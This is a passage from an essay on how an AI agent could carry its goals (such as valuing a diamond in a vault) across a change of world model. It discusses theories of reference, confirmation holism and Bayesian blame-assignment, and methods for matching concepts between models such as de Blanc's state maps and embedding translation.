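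On this view, someone on Earth who valued water in 1750 valued H₂O, and chemists later discovered that water is H₂O. A search for whatever fitted the predictions of 1750 would also have accepted XYZ. Putnam observes that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold, not just look like it, although few can test it. They rely on experts, and an agent that learned the word "diamond" from people might refer to diamonds in the same way.

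In Saul Kripke's version, which Raatikainen (2007) explains in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Other people then borrow the name, and they refer to the same thing as long as they intend to, even if they forget or misremember the original description. An agent with a new model is like these people, but it borrows the name from its earlier self, so it could give up all its old beliefs about diamonds and still value the same stones.

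Fred Dretske and Fodor explain reference by present causes rather than by a first naming. On Fodor's theory, a mental symbol means "horse" because horses cause it to occur, and would do so in other circumstances too. The theory is atomist because it explains the symbol's meaning without appeal to any other concept.

Either theory would rule out the compensating translation that reverses both the diamond and the wiring, because the agent acquired its concept from diamonds, not from empty vaults. Yudkowsky's diamond machine could also use this method. It would look up the stones its concept came from, find that its new physics describes them as nuclei with six protons, and value such nuclei.

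### Which kind the first naming picks out

Any sample belongs to many kinds. A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline and a mammal, so pointing at one does not settle which of these kinds the new word names. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, and Yudkowsky's question about carbon-14 is an instance of it. If every sample was ordinary carbon, the samples alone do not settle whether "carbon" also covers carbon-14.

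Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, concede that whoever introduces a name must have a general category in mind, such as "animal" or "material object". Raatikainen considers this a small concession, because the category does not identify the thing and later speakers need not know it. The concession matters more for an agent that is changing its model, since "the same mineral" is a concept the agent may also have to translate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concessions like this have moved the theory towards molecularism.

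An unbroken chain of speakers may not be enough either. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a mistake. An agent that relied only on the chain could not tell whether a value had drifted in this way.

### How a concept can apply to the wrong thing

If a symbol means whatever causes it, it seems nobody could ever apply it wrongly. Suppose a photograph held in front of the camera makes the agent form its "diamond in the vault" symbol just as reliably as a diamond does. The symbol should then mean "diamond or photograph", and an agent that valued what the symbol meant would be satisfied with a photograph, as in the webcam problem.

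Philosophers have tried several ways of excluding the photograph from the symbol's meaning. One is to count only what causes the symbol under optimal conditions. Dretske counts only what caused it while the thinker was learning it. Fodor argues that photographs cause the symbol only because diamonds do, whereas diamonds would still cause it if photographs did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these convincingly keeps errors out of a term's meaning.

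In the vault, optimal conditions would include normal wiring, which looks like the same auxiliary assumption that caused the trouble. An atomist can answer that the wiring only has to be normal, and the agent need not believe anything about it. That is a good answer about what the symbol means, but an agent that has to translate the symbol must still find out which conditions were optimal, and it needs its theory of cameras to do that.

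### Terms that refer to nothing

The people who introduced the word "phlogiston" were in causal contact with oxygen, because burning involves it. Critics object that the causal theory therefore makes "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, when it refers to nothing. Raatikainen replies that the theory was meant only for proper names and observable kinds, such as water, gold and tigers. "Phlogiston" was introduced by a description, roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", and no substance fits it. Similarly, "Jack the Ripper" would refer to nobody if each of the murders had a different culprit.

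This reply saves the causal theory but leaves an agent that valued phlogiston with nothing to value. It also implies that the content of some terms does come from a description, and the agent must then translate the terms in that description. The causal theory suits diamonds well because they are an observable kind. It is less helpful to an agent whose goal mentions something that only a theory describes.

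### Newtonian mass

A term can also have too many referents. Hartry Field discussed the most famous case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Relativity has two quantities that could be what Newtonians called "mass". Rest mass, m₀, does not depend on how fast a body moves. Relativistic mass does:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass stays the same when it speeds up, which is true only of rest mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concludes that the Newtonian word partially refers to both.

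Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* explains how such a word can still be useful. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" could have meant either "has more mass than" or "has more weight than". If one object has more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier. But if an object on the Moon has more mass and less weight than an object on Earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense.

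For mass, the size of the disagreement depends on speed:

| Speed | Relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by |
|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 5 parts in 10¹³ |
| 30 km/s, about the Earth's speed around the Sun | 5 parts in 10⁹ |
| 0.1 c | 0.5% |
| 0.6 c | 25% |

Suppose an agent that knows only Newtonian physics aims to have as much mass as possible in a storage ring, and then learns relativity. At 300 m/s, a tonne of material gains half a microgram of relativistic mass, so it hardly matters whether the agent values relativistic mass or rest mass. But if it values relativistic mass, accelerating its material from rest to 0.6 c achieves as much as adding a quarter more material, whereas if it values rest mass, the acceleration achieves nothing. The old goal did not specify which quantity to maximize, because the agent formed it at speeds where the two were almost equal.

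The agent could adopt Field's rule and prefer one outcome to another only if the first is better on both readings. It would then have no preference when the two readings rank the outcomes differently, which happens in the cases its new physics has introduced.

Not everyone accepts that the reference of "mass" is indeterminate. *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* defends the view that mass is a property a body has regardless of its motion, so the word kept its reference. Vargas (2009) notes that physicists have been dropping relativistic mass in favour of rest mass. This gives the agent a reason to choose rest mass, but a later preference among physicists is weak evidence of what Newtonians referred to. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues more generally that the imprecise definitions of theoretical terms do not normally make their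 reference indeterminate. Even if Papineau is right, an agent that pursues its goal far outside familiar conditions is more likely than most speakers to meet the exceptions.

### What the reply costs

If content is just reference, two concepts of the same thing have the same content, even for an agent that does not know they refer to the same thing. Kripke's example is Pierre, who grows up in Paris believing that "Londres" is pretty, moves to an ugly part of London, and decides that "London" is not pretty, without realising that they are one city. Pierre might well long to visit the city he calls "Londres" and to leave the one he calls "London". A utility function defined only over referents would both reward and penalise him for being in London.

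Fodor responds that Pierre has two mental symbols, which differ in form but not in content. Bilgrami objects that the puzzle can arise with a single name, as when someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and takes them for two people. The only reason to credit that person with two symbols is how they reason, and appealing to their reasoning brings back the connections between concepts that atomism was supposed to exclude.

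Under the causal theory, the agent must also find out what its concepts refer to by testing hypotheses about its own history and surroundings, and Duhem's argument applies to those tests too. Holism then limits what the agent can know about its goal, but does not change what that goal is. An agent deceived by reversed wiring still values the diamond but is wrong about whether it has one.

A defender of the concept-by-concept proposal cannot use this answer to Quine. The proposal counts a translation as successful if something in the new model matches every prediction the old model made about diamonds. On the causal theory, that thing may be to diamond what XYZ is to water, in which case the agent would have lost what it valued.

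## The reply that evidence can be divided among single hypotheses

The concept-by-concept proposal requires that single hypotheses, and not only bodies of theory, can have evidence. Many philosophers of science think they can. They accept that a hypothesis needs auxiliary assumptions to predict anything, but they argue that a successful or failed prediction can count for or against particular hypotheses within a theory. If a single hypothesis can have its own support, it might also have its own predictive content.

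### How far holists allow support to be divided

Non-distributive holism, as Sober (2004) defines it in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, is the view that evidence can confirm or disconfirm only a whole conjunction, such as "the diamond is in the vault and the wiring is normal", and never either half. Under distributive holism, evidence can affect the halves, but it must affect both in the same way. A distributive holist who sees an empty vault on the screen can become less sure that the diamond is there only by also becoming less sure that the wiring is normal.

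The cases of Uranus and Mercury show that scientists do not treat the halves alike, but holists attribute this to something other than evidence, such as a preference for simple theories.

Quine allowed some division of evidence among hypotheses. Morrison points out that he accepted that scientists could assess individual statements with probability and statistics, arguing from beliefs they already held. One can therefore hold that an experiment supports only a whole theory and still use other considerations to decide how much of that support each part receives. The dispute is about what those considerations are and whether they come from outside the hypothesis.

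### Bootstrapping

One method Morrison lists is the philosopher Clark Glymour's "bootstrapping," which means using a theory to calculate one of its own unknown quantities from some of the data, then testing the theory on the rest.

Take the law that a fixed amount of gas obeys PV = kT, where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and k is a constant that we do not know. We measure a pressure of 100 kilopascals, a volume of 30 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvin. The law then gives

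k = (100 × 30) / 300 = 10.

This does not yet test the law, because any three readings would have given some value for k. We now compress the gas to 20 litres and heat it to 400 kelvin. With k = 10, the law predicts a pressure of (10 × 400) / 20 = 200 kilopascals. If the gauge reads 200, the law has passed a test it could have failed. If the gauge reads 150, the second set of readings gives k = 7.5, which contradicts the value of 10 from the first set.

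Suppose someone adds a claim about the gas's smell to the theory. The enlarged theory still predicts 200 kilopascals, so a holist might say the reading supports all of it. But we did not use the claim about smell in either calculation, and no readings of pressure, volume and temperature could have conflicted with it. On Glymour's account, the reading supports the law but not the claim about smell.

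The method still relies on auxiliary assumptions. We would also expect a reading of 150 if the law is true and a quarter of the gas has leaked out. Glymour accepted this dependence and held that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a theory.

An agent could test "the diamond is in the vault" in this way by working out from the camera's picture whether the diamond is there and then checking the scale. But the compensating translation that reverses the diamond, the wiring and the scale's mechanism together passes the same test. Bootstrapping can separate the claim about the diamond from irrelevant claims, but not from the auxiliary assumptions the agent used in the calculation.

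### Sober's medical test

Sober argues that evidence can bear on a hypothesis without bearing on the auxiliary assumption at all. In the example, two companies make tests for tuberculosis. Each company tries its kit on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not, and uses the results to estimate how often the kit gives a positive result:

| Probability of a positive result | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
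|---|---|---|
| Patient has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Patient does not | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A patient, Newman, tests positive for tuberculosis, and we do not know which kit the clinic used. Sober applies the Law of Likelihood: an observation favours whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the kit came from Madison, and by 198 to 1 if it came from Middleton. Either way, it is strong evidence that Newman has tuberculosis.

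We can't draw a similar conclusion about the kit. If Newman is ill, the result slightly favours Madison, by 997 to 990. If Newman is healthy, it favours Middleton, by 5 to 2. Since we don't know whether Newman is ill, and may have no idea how probable that is, we learn nothing about the kit. The conjunction "Newman is healthy and the kit is from Madison" predicted a negative result with a probability of 0.998. The positive result counts heavily against the first half of the conjunction but not against the second. Both kinds of holism rule out such a difference.

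Scientists often arrange for their evidence to work like this. Galileo first checked his telescope on flags and inscriptions that he could also inspect up close, and then pointed it at Jupiter. What he saw was good evidence that Jupiter has moons, but little evidence about the telescope. The owner of the vault could likewise test the camera on objects whose presence is easy to confirm by hand. Sober acknowledges that there was room to doubt whether a telescope that worked across a harbour would also work on a planet.

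A holist can reply that the distinction between tested and assumed claims is pragmatic, not logical. The logic of the medical case does not determine that the illness is the claim under test and the kit's reliability the assumption. Sober compares only two kits, both of which work well, so the result favours illness whichever one the clinic used. The calculation also assumes that each kit's error rates are the same for everybody. Sober agrees that someone could question this assumption, and that whether holism is right about a given conjunction depends on the alternatives to it. Investigators choose which alternatives to consider, and they may choose differently later.

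This reply limits Sober's argument but does not defeat it, because investigators choose which alternatives to compare but not which of them the evidence favours.

Sober describes one pattern of alternatives for which the holist is right. Suppose you seem to see a printed page. Perhaps there is a page and your senses are working, or there is a salami and a demon is making salamis look like pages and pages like salamis. Both combinations predict the experience equally well, so the experience can't favour the page over the salami. The vault example has the same pattern when bad wiring reverses the picture.

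Now suppose that bad wiring makes the camera less reliable without reversing it. With normal wiring, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if there is one and 0.01 if there is not. With bad wiring, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The picture favours the diamond by 99 to 1 with normal wiring and by 9 to 1 with bad wiring. Whatever the probability of normal wiring, the diamond's presence raises the probability of the picture by between 0.8 and 0.98. D now has predictive content that the agent can state roughly without any opinion about which kind of wiring the camera has. The agent still needs to know that these are the only two kinds, and a new world model may add a third.

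### Dividing the blame by Bayes's theorem

Bayesians use prior probabilities, which Sober's method does not need, and can therefore divide credit and blame in many more cases, including those where the verdict on one claim depends on the other. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returns to an example from an earlier paper about the moon, which astronomers had found to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for this, and astronomers saw the agreement as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the theory and the observations disagreed, but astronomers treated this as only a minor embarrassment. Dorling asks whether such an uneven reaction could be rational.

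Let T be the relevant part of Newtonian theory. Let A be the auxiliary assumption that no other influence, such as friction from the tides, changes the Earth's rotation enough to noticeably affect the moon's apparent motion. Let E be the observed speeding up of that motion, which T and A together rule out. Dorling gives T a prior probability of 0.9 and A 0.6, and treats them as independent.

If A is false, some unknown influence is at work. Dorling puts the chance that it produces an effect of the right size and direction at 0.05, whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, some rival theory must explain the effect by itself. Dorling guesses that 2 per cent of the rivals' total probability belongs to theories that predict roughly this kind of effect, and that one in twenty of these would predict the right amount. The probability of the effect in this case is therefore 0.02 × 0.05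 = 0.001.

| Combination | Prior probability | Probability of E | Product | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T and not A | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| A and not T | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Dorling gives the exact value for T as 900/1003, which matches the table. The figure of one in twenty doesn't affect these results, because it is a factor in every product and cancels out.

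Dorling shows that the less probable of the two claims does not always lose more probability. If we swap the priors, so that T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T still falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. Newtonian theory keeps most of its probability because nearly all its rivals account for the observation just as poorly. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall in absolute terms. Many rival theories would have led people to expect the rise that occurred, so the failed prediction counted more heavily against Marx's theory.

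A failed prediction can raise the probability of a theory. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the predicted one by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the idea, because without such currents they had hardly any reason to expect such an effect.

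### The dispute over isolating the blame

In 2001, Michael Strevens proposed isolating the part of the change that comes purely from refuting the conjunction, by updating as if we had learned only that T and A are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Strevens defended it, and they replied.

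Dorling's example shows how much the idealisation can matter:

| Priors of T and A | T and A after Dorling's full calculation | T and A after learning only that they are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.783 and 0.130 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.560 and 0.067 | 0.130 and 0.783 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.751 and 0.165 | 0.083 and 0.908 |

In the second and third rows, the two methods imply that different claims are to blame. The results differ because E, besides refuting the conjunction, is fifty times less probable if A is true and T is false than if A is false. The isolated calculation leaves this out. Strevens could answer that the analysis is meant only for evidence that bears on A and T solely by refuting their conjunction. But Fitelson and Waterman are right that this is a substantial restriction, since astronomers could not have known whether the evidence met it without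 considering the rivals to Newton's theory.

Sober's more basic objection to any calculation of this kind is that nobody can say objectively how probable Newton's theory was, or how probable an observation would be if the theory were false. If the numbers are only someone's opinions, they give other people no reason to blame A. Dorling's defence is that the result holds even if the priors of T and A change a lot. But it does not hold if the 2 per cent changes by a similar amount. If rivals that keep A predicted E as well as an unknown influence does, the full calculation would give the same results as the right-hand column.

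This objection is less serious for an artificial agent than for a historian, because the agent has a probability distribution built into its world model and can calculate from it without persuading anyone. But the objection is right about where the numbers come from, and this matters more for content than for blame.

### Averaging over the auxiliary assumptions

The Bayesian calculation gives a single hypothesis predictions of its own. We average over whether A is true, as we averaged over the wiring to find what the diamond predicts:

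P(E | T) = 0 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

If T is false, the same method gives E a probability of 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0206. The truth of T therefore makes almost no difference to the probability of E, which is why the probability of T falls so little when E occurs. The auxiliary assumption A makes a large difference, since E is 500 times as probable if A is false (0.05) as it is if A is true (0.0001).

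A defender of the concept-by-concept proposal could say that these averages are the predictive content that holists deny. Any agent with a complete probability distribution can calculate them for any claim it can express. But they change with the agent's opinion of A, just as the predictions about the diamond change with the agent's opinion of the wiring. If we raise the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.99, E becomes about a third as likely if T is true as if T is false, although nobody has revised T.

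The content of T also depends on what the agent thinks would be true if T were false. Dorling's 2 per cent is an average over all the rivals to Newtonian theory, including ones that nobody had thought of. Likewise, when the wiring is 90 per cent likely to be normal, the diamond raises the probability of the picture by 0.8 only if a vault without the diamond is empty. Suppose the agent learns nothing new about diamonds but comes to believe that, if the diamond is missing, there is an even chance that a thief has left a glass copy that looks the same on camera. The probability of the picture without the diamond then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the difference the diamond makes falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

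An agent can therefore divide credit and blame among its beliefs and still be unable to translate one of them in isolation. It can assign credit and blame using one distribution, in which it already knows which claim is T, but to translate a concept it has to compare figures from two distributions. Those figures can differ because the auxiliary assumptions or the rival hypotheses differ, even when the candidate in the new model is the right one.

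### Boge's limit on confirmation

Even when evidence is divided among single hypotheses, each hypothesis still has parts. Boge argues in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025) that these parts limit how much confirmation a general scientific hypothesis can receive. Boge's target is scientific realism, roughly the view that the success of our best theories gives us good reason to believe their claims about the world.

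The main example is Maxwell's equations, which commit us to the existence of currents and electromagnetic fields of a certain mathematical kind, and to a relation between them. We can't predict any particular measurement near a wire if we know only that such fields exist, or only that some things or other stand in that relation. Boge concludes that we can confirm these parts only by confirming the whole.

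The argument has four premises:

1. The parts of a general hypothesis gain confirmation only through confirmation of the whole.
2. The confirmation of the whole cannot exceed that of any of its parts.
3. Confirmation of the whole raises a part only if the evidence does not speak at least equally in favour of a rival that lacks this part.
4. There is usually such a rival.

Some part of the hypothesis therefore usually gains no probability from the evidence. The whole hypothesis can then never become more probable than that part was beforehand.

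The second premise is a theorem if we measure confirmation by the final probability. A hypothesis can't be more probable than anything it implies, because whenever it is true, its implications are true too. In one of Boge's proofs, part of the hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 both before and after the evidence. If the whole hypothesis started at 0.3, the evidence can raise it to at most 0.4. The limit is the prior of a part that gains nothing, which need not be the part with the lowest prior. If one part rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and another stays at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. Boge sometimes says that the lowest prior among all the parts sets the limit, which is too strong.

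Boge also restricts the parts of a hypothesis to its simple and relevant implications, following earlier work by Schippers and Schurz. Without this restriction, no evidence would ever count as fully confirming a hypothesis, because every hypothesis H implies the statement "H is true or E did not occur", and observing E can never make that statement more probable.

The first premise is plausible if we consider a part without any background beliefs, but a Bayesian agent always has some. It has opinions about how the fields would behave if they existed, and by averaging over these opinions it can usually calculate how their existence affects the probability of a measurement. A measurement can then raise the probability of the part directly, just as E lowered the probability of A.

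Boge presents the third premise as plausible but does not prove it. As a claim about probabilities, it is false. Suppose there are three theories, each with a probability of one third, and only the first includes the claim that a certain particle exists. An experiment produces a result that rules out the third theory and is equally likely under the other two. The probabilities of the first and second theories both rise to one half. The probability that the particle exists therefore also rises from one third to one half, even though the rival theory without the particle gained just as much as the theory with it.

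Boge could answer that this rise is not confirmation, since the paper says at the outset that not every increase in probability counts as confirmation. But the second premise is a theorem only about probabilities. If the probability of a part can rise without confirmation, the limit on the probability of the whole rises with it. Boge would then need a separate argument that we have no good reason to adopt the higher probability.

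Boge defends the fourth premise with cases from the history of science. Quantum electrodynamics accounts for all the known evidence that once supported classical electromagnetic fields, but represents the fields differently. In the eighteenth century, Needham and Buffon saw what they took to be living bacteria moving in boiled and sealed gravy, and concluded that life had arisen from dead matter. Their microscope was relatively good, but scientists now attribute the movement to collisions with molecules. These cases support the premise for general theories about things we can't observe, but they give much less reason to think that "there is a diamond in the vault" usually has an equally good rival after a thorough inspection.

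Boge's argument has more force for an agent whose goal mentions something like a classical field. Such an agent might hope to rely on whatever survives when it changes its model, as Maxwell's equations survived the change to quantum theory. Boge replies that these equations are only a schema until we say what kind of field they describe, and the two theories describe different kinds. The equations' survival may be a good reason to keep using them, but Boge doubts that it is evidence for their truth. An agent that valued the field would still have to decide what, if anything, in the quantum theory to value instead.

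## Translating all the concepts of a model together

An agent that valued a classical field could ask which translation of the whole old theory best fits the whole new one, and then value whatever the field becomes under that translation. This response is compatible with what Duhem and Quine say about evidence. The agent would judge a translation by how well the two complete models agree, which is the standard in the fourth step of Quine's argument, without needing to know what one concept predicts on its own.

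### De Blanc's pair of maps

The method de Blanc proposed in 2011 applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which the column for each state lists the probabilities of the next state. In the output matrix A, the column for each state lists the probability of each observation. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

De Blanc wanted the translation to depend only on this structure, not on the names of the states. If the two models have the same structure, each state should correspond to its exact counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, this should still be nearly true. The method has five steps:

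1. Choose a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old states.
2. Choose a map back, which takes each old state to a distribution over the new states. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.
3. Use each model to imitate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, translate the current state with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, A₀φ should be close to A₁, so that the old model predicts the right observations for each new state. The same must hold with the models exchanged.
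4. Add up all the errors and adjust both maps until the total is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by φ.

De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution q approximates another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. Suppose p makes an outcome certain. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.11 if q gives that outcome a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 if q gives it 0.5, and infinite if q rules it out. The divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The total to minimise is then

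Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each observation term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

This method translates all the states together, because the best value for any entry of φ depends on the other entries and on φ⁻¹, and the best values for those depend on every transition and observation in both models. If we changed what happens at one end of a model, the best translation of a state at the other end could change too.

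### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

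| New square | Old squares it corresponds to | New utility if the agent valued the right end | New utility if the agent valued square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, which de Blanc considers the most natural outcome. The right end has a clear translation because the agent always sees "right end" at new square 5, and only square 4 among the old squares produces that observation. If φ matched new square 5 to any other old square, the old model would sometimes predict the wrong observation there, and the total would rise.

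The middle square has no distinctive observation, so its translation depends on where the agent can go from it. A move to the right from the middle leads to new square 4, but a move to the right from old square 3 leads to the end of the corridor. If φ sent the middle square entirely to old square 3, the old model would therefore give zero probability to what actually happens, and the penalty would be infinite. Sending it entirely to old square 2 causes the same problem for moves to the left. An even split gives the actual result of each move some probability. Both corridors are symmetric, so neither old square is a better match, and the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from the search.

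De Blanc points out that translating a state into the other model and back almost recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, and the two inner squares of the old model return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the new model's middle square, which has no counterpart in the old model, returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

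The agent that valued square 2 now considers the middle square half as good, which its original goal did not imply. An agent with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which valued every step to the right equally, would have new utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. It would value the steps into and out of the middle square half as much as the others. The value of the middle square was an open question, like whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and the method settles it by choosing the map that best fits the dynamics.

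A state can have a sharp translation even when it shares its observation with another state. Suppose the sensor reported only "end" or "not end". The observations would no longer prevent φ from exchanging the two ends. But moving left at the left end leaves the agent where it is, while moving left at the right end takes it to a square that is not an end. A map that exchanged the ends would get both results wrong, so the actions still distinguish the two ends, provided that "left" is the same action in both models.

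The method can even translate a concept that no forecast depends on. In Baisero and Amato's corridor, the agent's predictive state in the middle cell does not show whether it is carrying a load. De Blanc's method compares how hidden states change, and an empty-handed agent becomes loaded only by arriving at the loading end. If the new model also represents the load, the two models' transitions match only when "loaded" in one is paired with "loaded" in the other. If the new model omits the load because it was useless for prediction, the agent loses this part of its goal.

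De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Hill climbing found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better map exists. An agent that stopped at one of them would act on a worse translation without knowing it. The maps also grow quickly with the size of the models. A model with one yes-or-no variable for a diamond and ten for other things has 2,048 states, so a map between two such models has about 4.2 million entries. With thirty variables in each model, the map would have about 10¹⁸. The method also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's camera, or when the new model divides time into different steps.

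### Matching concepts by their relations

De Blanc's maps connect the two models through fixed observations and actions. Some psychologists have asked whether concepts could be matched without such a connection. Fodor and Lepore had argued that if a concept's content depends on its place in a whole system, two people with different beliefs cannot share a concept. Fodor later added that calling their concepts similar does not help, because having similar concepts means sharing some beliefs, and people can share a belief only if they already share the concepts in it.

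Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, replied with a computer program. In their example, Joan and John both have a concept of a mushroom, but Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds. The program receives only a table of how dissimilar Joan's concepts are to one another and the same kind of table for John, without labels or information about the world.

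The program gives each pair of one concept from Joan and one from John a number between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. A pair's number rises if the two concepts stand at similar distances from other concepts, and rises more if the program is already starting to pair those other concepts with each other. It falls if other pairs that include either concept have high numbers. After several thousand rounds, most numbers have settled near 0 or 1.

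To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane to represent one person's concepts, then shifted each point slightly to produce the other person's. They repeated each test 1,000 times and counted how often the program matched every concept correctly:

| Concepts in each system | Random shift | All matches correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | under 50% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 74% |
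| 15 | 0.3% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 17% |

Larger systems were easier to translate when the shifts were small, because each concept had more relations to distinguish it from the others. Even the 17 per cent in the last row is far above chance, since a random matching of 15 concepts has less than one chance in a trillion of being right. The program usually matched either all the concepts correctly or none of them.

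The program could also separate two concepts whose distances to the other concepts were the same four numbers in a different order, by using the relations among those other concepts. When each person had one concept that the other lacked, such as "truffle" and "morel", the program matched the remaining three and left these two unpaired.

These results show that a concept can depend on its whole system and still have an identifiable counterpart in a slightly different one. They are weaker evidence about large changes of theory, because the shifts were tiny. When the shift rose from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, success with 15 concepts fell from 92 to 17 per cent. The program also relies on distances in Joan's and John's tables measuring the same thing on the same scale. Fodor could object that this is already a small piece of shared content. *ABSURDIST II* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2004) extended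 the program to systems with several kinds of relation, but someone still has to specify which relations in the two systems are of the same kind.

Goldstone and Rogosky's program can find that Joan's concept corresponds to John's, but not that either is about mushrooms, and they do not claim that relations are all there is to meaning. They also found that outside information about one pair of concepts helps the program match the others. With 15 concepts and a shift of 0.6 per cent, the program matched 31 per cent of the concepts correctly on average without such information. Giving it one correct pair would have raised this to at most 35.6 per cent if it had fixed only that pair, but the figure rose much further. An agent that keeps its sensors and actions starts with several pairs already fixed.

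### Translating between neural networks

Researchers have since tried relational matching on systems not designed for it. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that a neural network assigns to a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two networks give the same passage quite different lists, but we can easily train a translator if we have pairs of lists, one from each network, for the same passages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one without any such pairs.

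They gave their system, vec2vec, one network's embeddings of a million passages and another network's embeddings of a million different passages. It learned translations in both directions under three main constraints. A separate network trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones should be unable to do so. Translating an embedding there and back should recover it, much as de Blanc's two maps should nearly undo each other. Embeddings that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards. In an experiment on one pair of networks, removing either the round-trip constraint or the similarity constraint reduced accuracy to about zero.

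To score a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the target network's embedding of the same passage than to its embedding of any other passage in a large set, usually of 8,192:

| Test | Correct passage came first |
|---|---|
| Same kind of text as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 or fewer candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| To or from CLIP, a network trained on images and text | 0–72% |

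The ranges cover different pairs of networks. Pairs built on different base models gave the weakest results on medical records and were also hard to train. Only 3 of 15 attempts to translate between unrelated networks reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

A simpler method does better. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorts each network's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing π of clusters that makes

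Σᵢⱼ Sᴬᵢⱼ Sᴮπ(i)π(j)

as large as possible, where Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the tables of similarities for the two networks. This is close to what Goldstone and Rogosky's program does with its tables of distances. Dar repeats the procedure 30 times, uses the matched clusters to find an approximate rotation from one set of embeddings to the other, and then refines it. The correct passage came first in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, after less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and with 60,000 sentences in place of two million.

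Even here the search sometimes settled on a worse solution. For one pair of networks, this happened often with 20 clusters and less often with 30. The worse solutions still ranked the correct passage first about 90 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for searching a database, but an agent cares about particular concepts, such as diamonds, and a translation can get those wrong while getting most others right.

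The agent's problem is easier in one way, because the agent has both its old model and its new one and can feed them the same observations to get as many pairs as it likes. But an embedding describes a passage that both networks receive in full, while the states of a world model include things nobody has observed, which makes the agent's problem harder. The pairs help to translate these unobserved things only as far as the observations reveal them.

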